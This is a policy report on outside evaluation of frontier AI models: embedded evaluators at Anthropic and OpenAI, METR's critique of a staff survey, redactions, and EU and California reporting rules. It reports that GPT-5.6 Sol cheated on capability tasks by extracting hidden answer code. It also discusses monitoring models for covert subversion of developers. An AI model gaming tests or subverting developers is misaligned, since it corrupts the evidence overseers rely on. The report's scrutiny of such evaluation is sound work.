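On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require redactions.

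Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with the consultancy Accenture, which it pays. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It also says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A firm as large as Accenture hardly depends on one client, but a reader would still want to know about the payment.

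OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, the research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR also has a preliminary agreement, but only a preliminary one, to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

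Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also find the conditions unacceptable.

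The criticism seems right. An evaluator with employee-like access could follow an unexpected lead into another team's records, but Apollo will begin with models, checkpoints and data that OpenAI has selected. Apollo will therefore need to state in its reports who selected this material and what they left out.

### Safety claims and safety cases

OpenAI had published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September. They depend on two definitions, which Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. It should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must also state the uncertainties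 and the remaining risk.

These definitions overlap with the checklist's categories for objectives, conclusions and limitations, but they require less detail about what the testers did. Boeije and Willis start with the raw data and ask how researchers turned them into findings, whereas a company writing a safety case starts with the conclusion it needs and gathers support for it. The company can therefore more easily pass over a result that does not fit. OpenAI does want assessors to ask whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the safety case's conditions.

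One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. This is a null result, so readers need to know how Apollo searched, what it counted as an attempt, and how much of the internal use OpenAI monitored. If the monitors covered 80% of that use, even a perfect search of their records would leave the claim untested for the other 20%. Apollo has said its reports will include its methods and the questions it could not assess.

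Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that checking companies' claims is the best use of evaluators at present. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers most of the claims too vague to verify or disprove, and argues that outside investigators should instead form their own hypotheses about the risks and find ways to test them. This approach is closer to how cognitive interviewers and red-teamers work, since both often find faults that nobody had thought to make a claim about. A precise claim is still useful, because it commits the company to something an investigator can later show to be false.

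### METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report

OpenAI's principles would give developers time to fix the problems evaluators find before the findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if it were published before it was fixed. But if the error is in the developer's own report, the developer can correct it quietly and leave no public record of it. A METR review from the spring shows how an evaluator can prevent this.

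Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Cognitive interviewers examine survey answers of this kind.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR could also use material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

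The most important survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have had to choose the same answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

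Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

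A cognitive interviewer would probably also object that if some of the five had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven might have too. Anthropic selected people for follow-up because their answers implied more risk, so correcting misunderstandings could only make the overall result more reassuring. Asking all 16 how they had understood the question would have avoided this.

METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

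Some of METR's disagreements were more about the argument than the survey. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields. METR did not investigate that assumption deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its evidence out of the public report.

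METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reader told only that an outside evaluator "agreed with the conclusion" would not learn this.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended the original. In that version, METR had a "significant issue" with how Anthropic had presented the evidence, because it had counted the missing answer as a "no". In the updated version, METR had no issues with the presentation, although an appendix lists what METR removed. METR also expected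 Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. The criticisms of the survey itself remained, because people had already answered its questions and rewording the report could not fix them.

Publishing both versions is a good model for any finding that a developer fixes before publication. It shows readers the fault, the correction and the dates, a record close to the audit trail that survey researchers recommend.

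### More access, more redactions

METR usually publishes the terms of its work alongside its findings. The table compares the February review with the Opus 5.5 evaluation and three other publications: METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol; Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*; and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

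| Subject and month of publication | Evidence from the developer | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report, May (METR) | Non-public documents and written answers | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June (METR) | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approval by communications and legal staff | No changes to conclusions or tone |
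| Claude Opus 5.5, September (METR) | Ten business days of access for testing | Review and editing of the summary | METR approved the final text |
| August risk report on misalignment, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal risk report only | Redaction and veto | Minor changes, no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November (METR) | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

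The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues had no redactions, but they based it on a single document and call it "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before the October arrangement and did not have the level of access that arrangement provided. The November assessment drew on much better evidence, but readers can check much less of it.

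METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

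Access still revealed information the public could not see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

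The difference matters because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

### Access, evidence and secrecy

Anthropic argues for confidential access because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. METR also considers it valuable for companies to be able to share technical details in confidence. Without that assurance, companies would presumably show evaluators less.

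Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main difficulty in its title and asks how to make the results of outside evaluators' access useful. METR, for instance, had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half of the time. But the model often cheated, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A reader given only one of them, without the grading rule, would have been badly misled despite METR's access.

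Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's safety practices, and scientists with different incentives could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time will prevent full openness. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident, for instance, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

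Six weeks after Cotra's article, METR's November assessment fell well short of this ideal. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety concern if faster AI research is itself dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more in any given case. The argument is much weaker for evidence about safeguards, because explaining how a company monitors its models might help an attacker but would hardly help a competitor build a more capable model.

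The evaluators also need to be judged because their independence is in dispute. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges had already argued that it would not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Part of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote before the October terms, but a right to publish still does not give METR the power to delay a release. METR made a similar admission about its June work for OpenAI, telling readers not to treat that evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

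These disclosures are at least an improvement on the seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, none of which earned a point for disclosing conflicts of interest.

### What staff tell an evaluator

An embedded evaluator also depends on what staff are willing to say. If staff are cautious, the evaluator will hear about fewer problems, and its report may look more reassuring for that reason alone.

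Apollo's terms with OpenAI also bar Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

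A report based on staff interviews should therefore disclose how many people the evaluator interviewed, who chose them, whether a manager was present, and how often the company declined to attest. It should also state what the company had told staff they could discuss, and it can give all these details without naming anyone.

### What an outside evaluator could vouch for

An evaluator could confirm parts of a developer's report that the public cannot check, much as third parties can under STREAM. The table is a proposal for applying this idea to the ten categories. It assumes that the evaluator can search the developer's records freely.

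| Category | What the evaluator could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research objectives | The harm and the decision named in a plan written before the test | Why the developer chose that harm over others |
| 2. Research design | Reasons that staff recorded at the time | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| 3. Ethics | Testers' contracts, pay and permissions | Whether testers felt free to stop |
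| 4. Participant selection | Who the testers were and which model version they used | Whether other testers would have found more |
| 5. Data collection | The number of tests in the logs, including abandoned ones | Tests that left no log |
| 6. Data analysis | A sample of verdicts, by grading them again | Errors outside the sample |
| 7. Findings | The counts of attempts and failures | Failures that no tester provoked |
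| 8. Conclusions, implications, and discussion | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Points on which experts would disagree |
| 9. Strengths and limitations | Testers' stakes in the launch and any expectations they wrote down | Blind spots that the evaluator shares |
| 10. Report format | That the unpublished documents match the public description | How other readers would interpret them |

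A general endorsement would hide these differences. For the February risk report, METR could vouch for the wording of the survey because it had the questions, but it had only summaries of the conversations about the five higher answers, so it could not vouch in the same way for how Anthropic interpreted them.

Data collection is probably where an embedded evaluator could add most, because readers have no other way to learn how many tests a developer started. An invented statement might read:

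> The company's report describes 14 tests. We searched its computing logs for March to May and found 19. The company told us it had abandoned the other five because of software faults. The logs confirm this for three but show completed runs for the remaining two. The company declined to let us publish the results of those two tests.

This reveals no prompts, training methods or test questions, but it tells readers that two completed tests are missing from the company's report.

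## What European and US rules require evaluation reports to say

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators bind only the companies that chose to sign them. The laws in Europe and California apply more widely. A company that follows the European Union's code of practice sends the regulator a long report, and the public may see only a summary. California requires a much shorter report that anyone can read.

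### The European code and its model report

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to manage the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the safety rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describe one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it another way. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

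A signatory must write a model report before putting a model on the European market. The report must give all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers fully elicit its abilities. These rules cover red-teaming as well as benchmarks.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples are better evidence than one example chosen by the developer, but five may be too few to reveal a grader's errors. In the invented test of a medical chatbot, the AI grader missed 10 of the 12 failures in 120 conversations. Five random conversations would have a 36% chance of including at least one of those 10. The regulator can ask for more samples, and 30 would raise the chance to 95%.

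The code also requires a signatory to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed. The signatory must describe how it decided to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to what Reed and colleagues found missing from the 2025 reports. If Anthropic followed the code for Claude Mythos 5.2, European officials should have a fuller explanation of the biology decision than the one Mowshowitz found inadequate.

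Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory can go without them if its model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The report must explain why the signatory chose its evaluators or had none, describe the access and resources they had, and include their reports where confidentiality allows. The code's three qualifications for evaluators concern expertise, information security and willingness to protect commercial secrets. No reporting rule explicitly requires the developer to disclose what it paid an evaluator. The standard may become clearer, because the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, the AI Office, has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose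 AI models*.

The AI Office receives the full model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards, and it can describe the results at a high level. The full report might therefore be auditable only by officials.

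Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Existing models have another year before enforcement, according to Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the companies behind the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

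### California's transparency report

SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Smaller companies need to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

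Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own safety framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them. An invented company might write:

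> We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework, using automated tests and expert red-teaming. It remained below every threshold. Two outside organisations tested it for a week each. We applied the safeguards our framework requires.

That paragraph touches on all four subjects, but it is unclear whether a court would consider it adequate. It leaves out the model version, the number of attempts, the grading rule and the reasons for the conclusion. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will, in one of three listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Bad advice from a chatbot to individual patients would not meet that definition.

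A developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a good rule, but it may have little effect on a summary, because a developer that leaves a test out of its summary has not redacted anything and so has nothing to explain.

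Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the European limit of 3% would be $15 million. The law also penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

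Without outside checks, it may be hard to get the evidence needed to prove that a statement was misleading. In July 2025, SB 53 would have required developers to undergo a yearly third-party check, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). The enacted law does not require one. ARI, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The law does protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report violations, so they could provide some evidence.

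### Both sets of rules against the ten categories

Neither text mentions the ten-category checklist, so the matches below are an interpretation. "Required" in the European column means required of companies that signed the code.

| Category | EU model report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research objectives | Required: the risks and how each could arise | Partly required: a summary of the risk assessments |
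| 2. Research design | Partly required: how tests worked; reasons for some choices of method, on request | Developer's choice |
| 3. Ethics | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| 4. Participant selection | Partly required: model versions; why the developer chose its outside evaluators | Partly required: how far outside evaluators took part |
| 5. Data collection | Partly required: elicitation, access and resources, but not the stopping rule | Developer's choice |
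| 6. Data analysis | Partly required: scoring, but not disagreements between graders | Developer's choice |
| 7. Findings | Required: all relevant results, with random samples | Partly required: a summary of results |
| 8. Conclusions, implications, and discussion | Required: a detailed justification for accepting the risks | Partly required: steps taken under the developer's framework |
| 9. Strengths and limitations | Partly required: uncertainties, assumptions and limits of safeguards, but not testers' expectations | Developer's choice |
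| 10. Report format | Partly required: samples and available outside reports | Developer's choice |

SB 53 does not require a developer to explain how its results led to its conclusion about a particular model. The developer's published framework must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a reader may find the general method there, but that would not explain why a score of, for example, 3 out of 10 kept one model below a threshold.

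The European rules also leave gaps. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that evaluation involves judgements, such as when to stop testing, which companies do not have to disclose as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is slightly too strong for signatories, which must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. However, officials have to know what to request, and members of the public cannot request these records.

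GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, human comparisons and formats. It also finds that evaluations cover trusted-access programmes, where approved customers get a model on different terms, less consistently. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations is one such arrangement.

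### Guidance in 21 governance frameworks

Besides scoring reports, Staufer and colleagues checked whether 21 laws, guidelines and company policies explicitly required or recommended reporting on each of the nine features in the researchers' format. Only eight documents covered the integrity of the process, which includes how a company chooses and pays its evaluators, and only two covered evaluators' access and resources.

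The published scores show that most governments offered less guidance than the companies did. Of the six regulatory regimes in the sample, the EU's covered all nine features and the other five covered at most two. Each of the six company policies covered five to eight. However, the regimes included a Brazilian bill that had not passed and optional guidance from Singapore. The yes-or-no scoring also counted a recommendation the same as a legal duty.

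A policy does not guarantee that reports will follow it. Anthropic's policy earned the point for integrity, but the company's Claude 3 model card, which the same researchers scored, earned none.

Some of these rules have changed since Staufer and colleagues scored them. They scored the third draft of the European code, and an enforceable law now backs the final version. For the United States, they scored an executive order by President Biden that the next administration repealed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers outside evaluators' involvement but not their access or pay, so it does little to address the two features that the 21 frameworks covered least.

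### The first year of SB 53 and the federal alternative

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks by trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies say. It treats basic choices as still open a year after the law passed, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It calls the law a critical first step and says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

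This suggests that the "trust" half of the arrangement is further along than the "verify" half. It is too early to judge the law by its results, partly because the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The study also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.

Federal law may override state rules on advanced AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation in this area, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

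The federal government has sought early access to models instead of published reports. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for officials to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

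In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not release information about the arrangement. Officials who can test a model themselves may learn more than they would from any company's report. But outsiders cannot judge the quality of those tests or know what result would lead officials to object to a model's release. The short report California requires at least gives the public a statement that someone can later disprove if it is false.

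### Should a detailed checklist be law?

California's legislature made part of the case for a legal checklist in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that developers' reporting is not consistently sufficient and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The law's duties are mandatory but hardly standardised, since each company decides what its summaries contain. With a common list of required facts, readers could compare two companies' tests, and an official could point to a missing item without first proving that a statement was misleading. Evidence from medical journals also suggests that a checklist may achieve little unless somebody enforces it.

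One objection is that test methods change faster than laws. A law written in early 2025 might have required virology scores in the single-answer format, which made o3 look no better than o1. The European code partly avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a standard that rises as methods improve. But a company and a regulator can disagree far more easily about what is state of the art than about whether a report gives the number of trials.

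The other objection is that companies may fill in the checklist without thought. A legal duty might encourage this, because lawyers would look for the least revealing answer that complies. This objection is strong against a long list of broad questions, but weaker against requiring exact facts that an official can compare with the company's records.

Legal requirements are therefore best suited to facts that matter whatever the test method, such as the version tested, how many tests were started and how many were published, who paid the evaluators, and which results would have changed the decision. Guidance on particular methods would fit better in voluntary checklists such as STREAM, which can be revised without waiting for a legislature. Nobody appears to have tried this division, and even the number of tests started would need a careful legal definition.

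Voluntary standards can also fill in the details of a legal duty. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single format for reports on internal use that is meant to satisfy the European code and the laws of California and New York. They point out that Anthropic used one of its models internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

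SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty. If a company wrote the ten categories into its framework, California could fine it for ignoring them. But the same rule gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, since writing "we report our evaluations appropriately" is much less risky than promising to disclose every abandoned test. A company can also drop a promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

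European officials can add detail without changing the Act. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a detailed checklist for the part of the code on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. A similar checklist for model reports could ask when and why the testers stopped, and what the company paid its outside evaluators.
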